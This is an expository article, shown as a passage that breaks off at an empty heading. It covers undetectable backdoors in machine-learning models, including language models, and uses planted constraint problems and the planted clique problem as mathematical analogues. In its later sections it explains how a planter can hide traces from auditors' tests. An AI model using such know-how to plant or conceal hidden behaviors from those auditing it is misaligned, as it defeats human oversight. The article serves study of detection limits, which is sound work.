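# Can training plant behaviors that are statistically invisible among naturally learned ones?

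## What it means for a planted behavior to be invisible

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behavior that someone deliberately planted, together with a secret that activates or exploits it. For years, security researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers and language models and developed tools to detect them. Cryptographers have studied the narrower question of whether a backdoor can exist that no tool would detect. Ordinary training also produces odd behaviors that nobody intended, and a planted behavior might pass for one of those.

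*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can easily check its accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may have built in a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, bring an approval, and it could sell the right digits to applicants. Applications with the right changes are so rare in ordinary business that the accuracy check will almost surely miss the backdoor. The bank has only the one trained model and can't see how the company made it, so it must decide from that model alone whether it contains a backdoor.

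### Weights, triggers and quirks

The model in such cases is usually a neural network, a program that converts an input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in successive layers to produce an output. The multipliers are called weights. Training typically starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model has billions of weights, and few of them mean anything on their own, so even a user who has all of them cannot tell by reading them what the network will do on an input nobody has tried.

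A trigger is the input pattern that sets off a planted behavior. It can be as simple as a sticker that makes a traffic-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In the bank's case, it is a particular set of digits, which may differ from one application to the next so that only someone with a secret key can work them out.

A natural quirk is an odd, unintended response to some input, produced by ordinary training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model described a library of icons when given "fort awesome" but a game about building forts when given "fortawesome". Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and "fortawesome" is a single token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces many such failures to tokens in the vocabulary that hardly occur in the training text,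 so the model never properly learns them. *GlitchPatch* reports that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

To an outsider, a specific string that reliably produces a wrong answer looks much like a trigger. This resemblance caused trouble for TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and had teams try to identify which ones had them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes false alarms as a major issue throughout, because when a network consistently misclassified some category, it was hard to tell whether the cause was a backdoor or bad training.

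### A test between two distributions

Honestly trained models are odd too, so the bank can't judge its model by oddness alone. It has to compare how probable the model would be under honest and dishonest training. Training involves chance in the starting weights, the choice of examples and their order, so an honest procedure can produce many different models, some more probable than others. The distribution of these models is the null distribution. A procedure that deliberately hides something has its own distribution, the planted distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor, compare an honest training algorithm with a backdooring one in this way.

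*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) frames the comparison as a game. A fair coin flip determines whether the training data stay clean or an attacker replaces some examples with altered ones. The same algorithm then trains a model on the resulting data. A detector receives the trained weights and some fresh clean examples and guesses whether the attacker altered the data, where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

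A test's advantage measures how far it improves on that:

advantage = Pr("planted" on a planted instance) − Pr("planted" on a null instance)

A test's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any test could have, however long it runs. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes, this distance equals ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

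Suppose the null distribution is a fair coin and the planted one is a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. After one flip, the best rule is to answer "planted" on heads. This rule answers "planted" 60 percent of the time for the biased coin and 50 percent of the time for the fair one. Its advantage is therefore 0.10, which is the distance between the two distributions because no other rule does better. With ten flips, the best rule is to answer "planted" on six or more heads, which happens with probability 63.3 percent for the biased coin and 37.7 percent for the fair one, so the distance rises to about 0.26. With a hundred flips, the threshold is 56 heads, the probabilities are 82.1 and 13.6 percent, and the distance is about 0.69.

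In the game of Pichler and colleagues, the lowest possible error for a tester who knows both distributions is one half minus half the total variation distance between them. For the coins, that is 45 percent after one flip, 37 percent after ten and 16 percent after a hundred. A neural network is a single draw from its distribution, but it contains many weights, so an auditor who sees them all is roughly in the position of someone who sees a hundred flips. A plant that barely shifts each weight may therefore still be detectable, and it is completely hidden only if the distance is small for all the weights taken together.

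A test with a high advantage can still produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and an auditor applies a test as good as the hundred-flip rule. For every thousand models, the test will flag on average 0.8 backdoored models and about 135 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Calculating the advantage also requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Pichler and colleagues observe that the results reported for almost all published defenses cover only models with backdoors, so they don't show how often the defenses would flag a clean one.

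### No test, no fast test, no test so far

People use the word "undetectable" for claims of very different strength.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the total variation distance between the planted and null distributions is near zero, so that no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computation it uses. If the distance is 0.02 and the two cases are equally likely, the best possible test is wrong 49 percent of the time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves such a result for a restricted class of networks, against an auditor with white-box access, who sees all the weights. Any further evidence has to come from outside the weights, for instance from a record of how the trainer drew its random numbers. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can do no better, because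 anyone who has the weights can run the model and make the same queries.

Computational undetectability is weaker. A slow test can detect the planted behavior, but under a stated hardness assumption, no polynomial-time test can. As the problem size n grows, the advantage of every polynomial-time test falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The slow test may try every possible secret, and a 256-bit secret has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The hardness assumption may be false, in which case a fast test could exist. The guarantee also describes only what happens as n grows, so an auditor can infer little from it about one network of fixed size unless the proof gives concrete running times.

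Whether a planted behavior is invisible can depend on the auditor's access to the model. One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier contains a checking procedure that takes over when an input carries a valid signature. A black-box auditor will almost never hit on a valid signature, and so sees only the original classifier's behavior. A white-box auditor may find the checking procedure, however, because the construction doesn't hide it. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, but this example shows that the converse fails.

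Often, though, "undetectable" means only that the tests somebody tried did not work. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that most earlier work used the word in this colloquial sense, and that the result was a cat-and-mouse game between new attacks and new detectors. Such a claim no longer holds once somebody finds a test that works. A white-box auditor therefore has good reason to look for a statistic of the weights that hasn't been tried. A black-box auditor can try other inputs, but no number of normal answers rules out a planted behavior on the inputs that remain untried.

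A detector's success also shows only that it works on the distribution of planted models it was tested on. In one TrojAI round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated planted from clean models perfectly, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues report that on twelve models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing.

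For a given pair of distributions, a proof that no test can tell them apart implies that no fast test can, and so that any fast test already tried has failed. The reverse implications don't hold. A slow test may work even if no fast one does, and an easy test may work even after ten others have failed.

### Telling, finding and proving absence

An auditor may want to tell whether someone planted anything (detection), find the trigger or the secret (recovery), or prove that nothing was planted (certification). Success or failure at one of these tasks is often weak evidence about the others.

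A white-box auditor who spots the checking procedure in the signature construction has good reason to suspect a planted backdoor. But without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The bank would know that its classifier had a backdoor but have no practical way to produce an application that triggered it.

Even someone who finds the secret may not be able to tell whether it was planted. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the secret is a list of whole numbers that can be added to any input to make a very different input with almost the same output. An exhaustive search would eventually find it, but the same search would also find such lists in honestly made networks of this class, which contain them by chance.

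CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a behavior in a real product that could be measured but not traced to a cause. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with public weights, to write code for 50 tasks, with and without irrelevant remarks about who the code was for. Without the remarks, 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check of 85 of them put its accuracy at 91 percent. CrowdStrike could not establish why the rate rose. It thought deliberate training for insecure code was unlikely, and suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had taught it negative associations that also affected its code. White-box access did not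 settle the question, which was about how the model had been trained.

Certification is the most demanding of the three. A detector that finds nothing does not certify that a model is clean, because, as Reese and colleagues note, false negatives are always possible. A proof of undetectability also rules out useful certificates. Suppose a certifier never passes a planted model and passes honest ones with probability p. Used as a test to distinguish planted models from honest ones, it has advantage p. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of models is at most 0.02, the certifier can pass at most 2 percent of honest models, so it is nearly worthless to an honest trainer. Under computational undetectability, the same argument applies to every fast certifier. The converse does not hold, since proving that a model has no plant may be impossible even where detectors catch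 most plants. A user who can neither detect a plant nor certify its absence may still be able to limit the damage, for example by wrapping the model in a procedure that reduces the effect of small changes to the input.

### Solutions by chance and solutions on purpose

Random constraint problems reproduce this situation in a form simple enough to analyze exactly. Such a problem asks for values of many unknowns that satisfy many randomly drawn rules. Suppose there are 100 unknowns, each either yes or no, and 300 rules, each of which picks three unknowns at random and forbids one of their eight joint settings. Any fixed assignment satisfies a given rule with probability 7/8, so the average number of assignments that satisfy all the rules is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about five trillion. These solutions arise by chance, without anyone planting them.

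Someone can hide a solution in a problem by first choosing an assignment and then drawing only rules that permit it. The finished problem looks like any other list of rules, and it typically has many accidental solutions besides the planted one. A solver who finds a solution cannot tell from the solution itself whether it was planted. The accidental solutions correspond to natural quirks, and the planted solution corresponds to the planted behavior. Detection corresponds to telling whether the rules were drawn to permit a chosen assignment, recovery to finding a solution, and certification to proving that none exists.

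The comparison with constraint problems is almost literal for the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the random first-layer weights act as the constraints and the secret list of whole numbers is a solution to them. It is looser for trained networks in general, because researchers have not agreed on a null distribution for the models that ordinary training produces. In a constraint problem, they know the null distribution because they define exactly how instances with nothing planted are generated.

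## How a solution can be hidden in a random constraint problem

Two standard examples of constraint problems are graph coloring and k-SAT. In graph coloring, the unknowns are the vertices of a graph, the possible values are q colors, and each edge requires its two vertices to have different colors. In k-SAT, the unknowns are yes-or-no variables and the constraints are clauses. A clause consists of k literals, each of which specifies a value for a different variable, such as "variable 5 is yes". An assignment satisfies the clause if it makes at least one of these literals true. A 3-SAT clause therefore rules out exactly one of the eight joint settings of its three variables, like the rules in the earlier example with 100 unknowns.

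An ordinary random instance of graph coloring is a graph with n vertices and m edges placed at random. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) describes the most natural way to plant a solution in one, which is to give every vertex a random color and then place edges at random, but only between vertices of different colors. In k-SAT, the planter picks a random assignment and then draws only clauses that it satisfies. The paper introduced the term "quiet planting" for cases in which the hidden solution leaves almost every other property of the instance unchanged.

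### Why planting favors instances with many solutions

Suppose there are T possible k-SAT instances with n variables and m clauses, all equally likely under the null distribution. By symmetry, every assignment satisfies the same number of them, say C. The planter picks one of the 2ⁿ assignments and then one of the C instances compatible with it. An instance G with N(G) solutions can arise in N(G) ways, one for each solution the planter might have started from, so its planted probability is N(G)/(2ⁿC). Its honest probability is 1/T. The average number of solutions of an honest instance is E[N] = 2ⁿC/T, so dividing one probability by the other gives

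planted probability of G / honest probability of G = N(G) / E[N]

An instance with twice the average number of solutions is thus twice as likely to come from the planter as from the honest procedure.

A small case illustrates the identity. Take three variables and two clauses, where each clause mentions all three variables and so forbids one of the eight assignments. The honest procedure draws the same clause twice with probability 1/8, which leaves seven solutions. Otherwise six remain, so the average is 6.125. A planter who has fixed an assignment draws only from the seven clauses that permit it, and so repeats a clause with probability 1/7. Planting therefore makes repeats 8/7 times as likely, which is exactly the seven solutions a repeat leaves divided by the average of 6.125.

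For graph coloring, the identity is only approximate, because colorings that use some colors much more than others are compatible with fewer graphs. *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (2012) therefore describes the planted probability as roughly proportional to the number of solutions. The correction is small because nearly all colorings use the colors almost equally.

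Since N/E[N] is the ratio of the two probabilities, no test can do better than counting the solutions and answering "planted" when there are more than average. The advantage of this test is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which equals half the average of |N/E[N] − 1| over honest instances. In the small case, the advantage is 1/7 − 1/8, or about 0.018. On a large instance, though, counting the solutions could take longer than the age of the universe.

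If N barely varies from one honest instance to the next, then N/E[N] is always close to 1 and planting changes almost nothing. The usual way to prove this is to compute the second moment E[N²], because the distance is at most

½ √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1)

For example, if the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² is 1.0016, no test can have an advantage greater than 0.02. If the ratio tends to 1 as the instances grow, the planted solution is statistically undetectable. We can often calculate the second moment, E[N²], because N² counts ordered pairs of solutions, so we only need the probability that two given assignments both satisfy the same random instance.

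At the other extreme, honest instances almost never have a solution. A 3-SAT instance with 100 variables and 300 clauses has about five trillion solutions on average. With 600 clauses, the average falls to 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.00002, so at most one honest instance in 49,000 has a solution. A tester can then try every assignment, answer "planted" if any of them is a solution, and almost never be wrong. This search is slow, but it works for every method of planting once there are enough constraints.

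### Contiguity

Between these extremes, planting can leave a faint trace that persists but never becomes conclusive. Triangles in a graph are one example. Under a random 3-coloring, three edges that share no vertices are all properly colored with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. The three edges of a triangle are all properly colored with probability only 6/27, because its vertices need three different colors. Planting a 3-coloring therefore produces, on average, three quarters as many triangles as purely random edge placement.

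In a large random graph whose vertices have two edges on average, the mean number of triangles is 4/3, however many vertices there are. With a planted 3-coloring it is 1. A tester who answers "planted" when there is at most one triangle will give that answer for 73.6 percent of planted graphs and 61.5 percent of unplanted ones, a difference, or advantage, of 0.12. *Planting colourings silently* (Bapst, Coja-Oghlan and Efthymiou, 2014) showed that short cycles such as triangles account for essentially all the variation in the number of colorings, for a wide range of average degrees. Applying the paper's formulas to cycles of every length in this example limits the advantage of any test to about 0.19. So the planted coloring is not strictly undetectable, but even a tester with unlimited time would be wrong at least 40 percent of the time if planted and unplanted graphs were equally common.

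Mathematicians call this contiguity. Two sequences of distributions are mutually contiguous if every event whose probability tends to zero under one also has a probability that tends to zero under the other. If planted and honest instances are mutually contiguous, any test whose false-alarm rate tends to zero also has a detection rate that tends to zero.

Contiguity can also hold for instances together with their solutions. Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller (2018), in *The Replica Symmetric Phase of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compare a planted instance and its planted solution with an unplanted instance and one of its solutions picked at random. For the problems they study, these pairs are contiguous whenever the instances alone are. Even a tester who obtains the planted solution then cannot reliably tell it from one that arose by chance.

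### The condensation threshold

As constraints are added, the number of solutions of a typical honest instance eventually becomes exponentially smaller than the average number, and a few exceptional instances with enormous numbers of solutions account for most of the average. The density of constraints at which this begins is the condensation threshold. Below it, the typical number of solutions equals the average up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential in n.

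The identity shows why quiet planting fails after this change. Suppose almost all honest instances have fewer than e^(−εn) times the average number of solutions, for some fixed ε above zero. Planting multiplies the probability of each of these instances by less than e^(−εn), so together they make up a vanishing share of planted instances. Nearly all planted instances therefore have at least e^(−εn) times the average number of solutions, while almost no honest ones do, so a tester who counts solutions can tell the two distributions apart almost perfectly.

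Using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, Krzakala and Zdeborová predicted in 2009 that planted and honest graphs are equivalent up to the condensation threshold. In their account, the colorings of a random graph split into exponentially many separate clusters as edges are added. Below the threshold, the planted coloring lies in one of very many similar clusters. Above it, the planted coloring's cluster contains more colorings than all the others combined, and at a still higher density that cluster is the only one left. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved the prediction in 2018 for graph coloring with three or more colors and for several other symmetric problems. They showed that planted and honest instances are contiguous below the threshold and that an exponential-time test can distinguish them above it.

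For graph coloring with a large number of colors q, the threshold is at an average degree of about (2q − 1) ln q − 2 ln 2. Random graphs without a planted coloring stop being colorable by about (2q − 1) ln q − 1. The errors in both formulas vanish as q grows. For ten colors, they give 42.4 and 42.7. A planter can therefore hide a coloring at almost any average degree where graphs without a planted one are still colorable.

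Some problems have no gap. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) studies problems in which changing any single variable in a solution breaks a constraint. One example requires exactly one "yes" among the three variables of each constraint. The paper's calculations, which are only partly rigorous, indicate that planting in such problems stays quiet until honest instances no longer have solutions. Beyond that point, the planted solution is typically the only one, or one of a symmetric pair. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (2021) proves that contiguity also lasts until solutions disappear in a problem whose constraints are the rows of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. Bogdanov and colleagues apply the same identity to a neural network's weight matrix.

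A test that works above the threshold may be too slow to be practical. Krzakala and Zdeborová tried several solvers on graphs with planted 5-colorings. When the average degree was below 16 but already too high for an ordinary random graph to have a 5-coloring, none of the solvers found a coloring in reasonable time. Above 16, a standard method called belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each vertex's color probabilities from those of its neighbors, quickly found the planted one. They put this change at an average degree of (q − 1)² for q colors. For three colors, that is low enough that a planted coloring is easy to find at every density.

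### Three ways to plant in 3-SAT

These guarantees don't cover ordinary k-SAT. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues point out that its number of solutions can vary by a factor as large as e^(c√n), for some constant c, even between instances of the same size. An instance in which many variables each appear mostly with one request has more solutions than one whose requests are evenly split, and planting is more likely to produce such instances. A planter can avoid this bias by choosing the clauses more carefully.

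Under the planted assignment, each literal in a clause is either true or false, so a 3-SAT clause has one of eight patterns. Only the pattern with three false literals violates the clause. The simplest way to plant a solution is to use the other seven patterns equally often. A given literal is true in four of those seven, so the planted assignment makes about 4/7 of all literals true, whereas any fixed assignment would make about half of them true in an instance without a planted solution. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (Basu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple majority vote then reveals the solution. For each variable, the tester checks whether more clauses contain the variable itself, which favors "true", or its negation, which favors "false". Given enough clauses, the majority is almost always the planted value.

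A planter can remove this bias by also excluding the pattern with three true literals. Each literal is then true in three of the six remaining patterns, so counting single literals reveals nothing. But any two given literals agree in only two of the six patterns, instead of the half expected by chance. The planter can fix this too by using only the four patterns with an odd number of true literals (the three with one and the one with all three). Each literal is then true half the time, and each pair agrees half the time. The only remaining trace is that the number of true literals is always odd, which can be detected only by looking at all three literals together.

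| Patterns the planter uses | How many | A given literal is true | Two given literals agree | Number of true literals is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight (honest) | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one literal true | 7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Not all equal | 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Odd number true | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A tester who doesn't know the planted assignment can't see which literals it makes true, but can compare clauses that share variables. With 10,000 variables and 30,000 clauses, there are about 405,000 cases in which two clauses share a variable. In an instance with no planted solution, the two clauses match in about half of these cases, meaning that the variable is negated in both or in neither, with a standard deviation of about 320 cases. Under the simplest planting, the probability of a match rises to (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49. This adds about 4,100 matches, or 13 standard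 deviations, which makes the planting easy to detect.

To detect the "not all equal" planting this way, the tester needs pairs of clauses that share two variables. With 30,000 clauses there are only about 81 such pairs, and the expected excess of matches is 4.5, the same size as the random variation. With ten times as many clauses, the excess is ten times the random variation. For the odd-number planting, the tester needs pairs of clauses that share all three variables. Among 30,000 clauses there will almost certainly be no such pairs, and among a million there will be only about three.

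Removing these traces lets exhaustive search expose the planting with fewer clauses, because each further restriction on the patterns makes the planted kind of solution rarer in honest instances. In an honest instance, the average number of ordinary solutions falls to one at about 5.2 clauses per variable. The average number of assignments that leave no clause with all its literals equal falls to one at 2.4 clauses per variable. The planting that is hardest to see in simple counts uses assignments that make an odd number of literals true in every clause, and their average number falls to one at exactly one clause per variable.

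### How many constraints a fast test needs

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, turned this ranking into a general measure. A planter's method is a probability distribution Q over the true-false patterns of a clause. Its distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest group of literals whose joint pattern differs from fair coin flips. Formally, write true as −1 and false as +1. Then r is the size of the smallest non-empty set S of positions for which

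Q̂(S) = 2⁻ᵏ Σ Q(y) ∏ᵢ yᵢ ≠ 0

where the sum runs over all patterns y and the product over the positions i in S. The three plantings in 3-SAT have r = 1, 2 and 3.

A tester needs pairs of clauses that share r variables, so counting these pairs suggests how many clauses it needs. A set of m clauses on n variables contains on the order of m²/nʳ such pairs, which become common once m is well above n^(r/2). For 10,000 variables, ignoring constants and logarithms, that threshold is 100 clauses when r = 1, 10,000 when r = 2 and a million when r = 3. Feldman and colleagues gave an algorithm that recovers the planted assignment from about n^(r/2) log n clauses, in time proportional to that number.

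They also proved a lower bound for a large class of tests, the statistical-query algorithms. Each query evaluates a function of a single clause and returns its value on a random clause, or an estimate of its average, so the algorithm never has access to the whole list of clauses. Many standard methods can work this way, including simulated annealing, spectral methods that look for large eigenvalues, and most approaches to convex optimization. If each answer can take about n^(r/2) different values, such an algorithm needs roughly n^(r/2) random clauses even to detect the planting, which matches the number used by the algorithm above up to logarithmic factors. With yes-or-no answers, the bound rises to about nʳ.

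The lower bound requires no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms outside this class. One such algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, which quickly finds the solution in the odd-number planting at any density. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that if the planter mixes in some completely random clauses, which make Gaussian elimination fail, every polynomial-time algorithm needs about n^(r/2) clauses. Their earlier conjecture was broader and excluded elimination in a different way. Applebaum and Lovett disproved it by combining elimination with guesses for some of the variables.

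If the planter mixes in random clauses, the planted assignment fails to satisfy some of them. In 3-SAT the planter can't avoid this, because only the odd-number planting and its noisy versions reach r = 3. Longer clauses allow other plantings. Feldman and colleagues describe a 4-SAT planting in which a clause has one true literal with probability 3/8, two with probability 3/8, three with probability 1/8 and four with probability 1/8. Every clause is satisfied, and single literals and pairs are balanced. But three given literals are all true with probability 5/32, compared with 4/32 for fair coins. So r = 3, and statistical-query algorithms need roughly n^1.5 clauses, even though the planter never uses a strict parity rule.

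When the number of clauses is a large multiple of n, random instances without a planted solution almost never have any solution, so exhaustive search can detect a planted one. When r is at least 3, the known fast tests need far more clauses, about n^(r/2). Between these two clause counts, a slow test can detect the planted solution, but if the conjecture holds, no fast test can detect it in the noisy version.

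The change from slow to fast is gradual. Basu and colleagues gave a family of algorithms with an adjustable parameter ℓ, which run in time n^(O(ℓ)) and need about n log n × (n/ℓ)^(r/2 − 1) clauses when r is at least 2. For r = 4, doubling ℓ halves the number of clauses needed and roughly squares the running time. The best known algorithms for certifying that an honest instance has no solution follow the same trade-off when r takes its largest value, k. Anderson, Manohar and Xu (2026), in *Certifiable Near-Optimality*, showed that, up to minor caveats, the known algorithms for both tasks output an assignment together with a proof that no other assignment satisfies many more constraints. Researchers conjecture that the trade-off is the best possible, but the evidence comes from lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm.

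### Planting many solutions at once

Until recently, these methods could hide only one solution, or a few with a fixed relation to each other, because the planter chooses the pattern of true and false literals without regard to which variables are in the clause. If a second assignment differs from the planted one on exactly k variables, a clause will eventually have all its true literals on variables where the two assignments differ and all its false literals on variables where they agree. The second assignment makes every literal in that clause false, so it isn't a solution.

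Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, removed this limit by letting the pattern depend on the variables. For example, to plant three solutions in 3-SAT, the planter picks a clause's three variables, then decides whether the requests for the first two will be equal (both "yes" or both "no") or opposite. For each solution, exactly one of these choices makes exactly one of the two literals true, which is enough to satisfy the clause. One choice must therefore work for at least two of the three solutions, so the planter uses that one. The planter then makes the same kind of choice for the second and third variables to satisfy any remaining solution. Finally, a coin flip decides whether to reverse all three requests. This makes each request on its own a fair coin flip, so counting single literals reveals nothing.

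The general method uses error-correcting codes, which are sets of bit strings in which any two differ in many places. With a linear code of 2ᵗ strings, each k bits long and any two differing in at least r places, the planter can hide up to 2ᵗ − 1 solutions in k-SAT. The requests for any r − 1 variables in a clause still look like fair coin flips, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms need roughly n^(r/2) clauses to detect the planting. The planter can hide more solutions only by hiding them less well. In 7-SAT, standard codes can hide one solution up to about n^3.5 clauses, seven up to about n², or fifteen up to about n^1.5.

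The planter can also choose the distances between the solutions, meaning the number of variables on which any two differ. The solutions must stay secret, because a tester who knew them could check whether they satisfy the instance. To hide them, the planter starts with any set of assignments that has the desired distances and flips the same randomly chosen variables in each one, which leaves the distances unchanged. Gaussian elimination can break these instances too, unless the planter adds a little noise. Ahmadi and colleagues have supplied instances made this way to a US defense research program that tests new solvers, where they are among the hardest in use.

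## The planted clique problem, where slow tests succeed and fast tests are thought to fail

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. In the planted clique problem, an honest instance is a random graph on n vertices, where a fair coin flip decides whether each pair of vertices gets an edge. To make a planted instance, someone draws a graph the same way, picks k of its vertices at random and adds all the missing edges between them. The tester receives one graph and has to tell which procedure produced it.

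In the planted clique problem, almost the only thing to vary is the size of the clique, whereas a constraint problem has many adjustable features, such as clause length and the patterns the planter allows. This makes the gap between slow and fast tests easier to see. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, describe the conjecture that this gap is real as the oldest in average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on random inputs.

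The identity from constraint problems holds exactly here, with k-cliques in place of solutions:

planted probability of G / honest probability of G = (number of k-cliques in G) / (average number in an honest graph)

So the best possible test counts the k-cliques.

### Three cliques in a graph of 10,000 vertices

A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 50 million pairs. On average, half of them get an edge, with a standard deviation of 3,535 edges. The average number of natural k-cliques is the number of ways to choose k vertices times the probability that all k(k − 1)/2 pairs among them get an edge, or C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). This gives about 26,000 cliques with 20 vertices, 12 with 21 vertices and 0.0025 with 22 vertices. The largest natural clique therefore usually has 21 vertices. For very large n, its size is close to 2 log₂ n. That formula gives 27 here because it omits corrections that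 still matter at this size.

| Vertices in the planted clique | Average number of natural cliques of that size | Edges the planting adds, on average | The same in standard deviations | Advantage of counting edges | Best possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2⁵⁴ | 52.5 | 0.015 | 0.006 | below 0.008 |
| 40 | 2⁻⁴⁰⁸ | 390 | 0.11 | 0.044 | almost 1 |
| 300 | 2⁻⁴²⁹⁰⁰ | 22,425 | 6.3 | 0.998 | almost 1 |

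A graph with a planted 15-clique also contains about 2⁵⁴, or 19 quadrillion, natural ones. Across honest graphs, the number of 15-cliques has a standard deviation of only 1.5 percent of its average. By the second-moment bound, no test can therefore have an advantage above 0.0075, however long it runs. Almost all of the variation comes from the number of edges, since graphs with more edges have more cliques of every size. Counting edges therefore achieves most of the best possible advantage.

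A tester with enough time can detect a planted 40-clique, because an honest graph contains a clique that large with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰⁷. The tester can look for any clique of at least 22 vertices and answer "planted" if it finds one. This never misses the planted clique and gives a false alarm on at most one honest graph in 400. But the graph contains about 2 × 10²⁰ cliques of all sizes, and listing them at a billion per second would take about 7,000 years. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) gives the running time of such a search as n^(O(log n)). The exponent grows with n, though slowly, so the search takes more than polynomial time.

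Counting edges is fast but almost useless at this size. Planting the 40-clique adds about 390 edges on average, because half of its 780 pairs of vertices were already connected. A tester who answers "planted" whenever the count is more than 195 above the average for a graph with no planted clique will be right about 52 percent of the time.

With a planted 300-clique, the same test is wrong on fewer than one graph in a thousand. The number of edges at each vertex also shows roughly where the clique is. A clique vertex has about 150 more neighbors than an ordinary one, and the standard deviation is 50. About half of the 300 clique vertices exceed the average by 150 or more, but only about 13 of the other 9,700 vertices do.

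Large natural cliques are hard to find too. A simple greedy method picks a vertex, keeps only its neighbors, picks one of those and repeats. Each step halves the number of candidates, so with 10,000 vertices the method runs out after about 13 steps, well short of the largest natural clique, which has about 21 vertices. Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs*, note that no known polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques larger than the greedy method's by any fixed percentage as n grows. Their own algorithm finds a clique of (1 + η) log₂ n vertices in about n^((η²/2) log₂ n) time, which is faster than exhaustive search for η below 1 but not polynomial.

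### Why the limit is near the square root of n

Counting edges starts to work when k is comparable to √n, which is 100 in the example. Counting triangles or more complicated shapes might work for smaller k, and the low-degree method checks all such counts at once. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, describes the method as measuring a problem's difficulty by the smallest degree of a polynomial that solves it. A count of edges has degree 1, and a count of triangles has degree 3 because it multiplies three entries of the data.

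For a polynomial f, the method compares the change in its average with its ordinary variation:

(average of f on planted graphs − average of f on honest graphs) / (standard deviation of f on honest graphs)

If the largest value of this ratio over all polynomials of degree at most D tends to zero as n grows, no such polynomial separates the two distributions in this sense.

For planted clique, we can calculate the best ratio almost by hand. Write +1 for a pair with an edge and −1 for a pair without one. Any product of entries from different pairs averages zero on honest graphs and has variance 1, and different products are uncorrelated. On planted graphs, a product still averages zero unless all of its vertices lie in the clique, in which case it equals 1. If the product involves v vertices, its planted average is therefore about (k/n)ᵛ. The square of the best ratio is the sum of the squares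 of these averages, or about

Σ (k/n)²ᵛ

over all products up to degree D. A given shape on v vertices, such as a triangle, fits into the graph in at most nᵛ ways, so it adds at most (k²/n)ᵛ to the sum. When k is far below √n, k²/n is small and larger shapes add less and less. When k is far above √n, they add more and more.

In the example with 40 clique vertices, k²/n is 0.16. Single edges give a ratio of 0.110, and including every shape on three vertices raises it only to 0.120. With 300 clique vertices, k²/n is 9. Single edges then give a ratio of 6.3, and triangles alone, counted with these signs, give 10.9.

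Polynomials of higher degree can detect much smaller cliques. The number of 22-cliques in the graph is a polynomial of degree 231, and it detects the planted 40-clique almost perfectly, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. The usual conjecture is that, for natural problems, if all polynomials of degree up to about log n fail, then every polynomial-time test fails too. Researchers have since found counterexamples to general versions of this conjecture. A low-degree bound therefore proves that low-degree polynomials fail, but it is only evidence that other polynomial-time tests fail.

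### Faster algorithms near the limit

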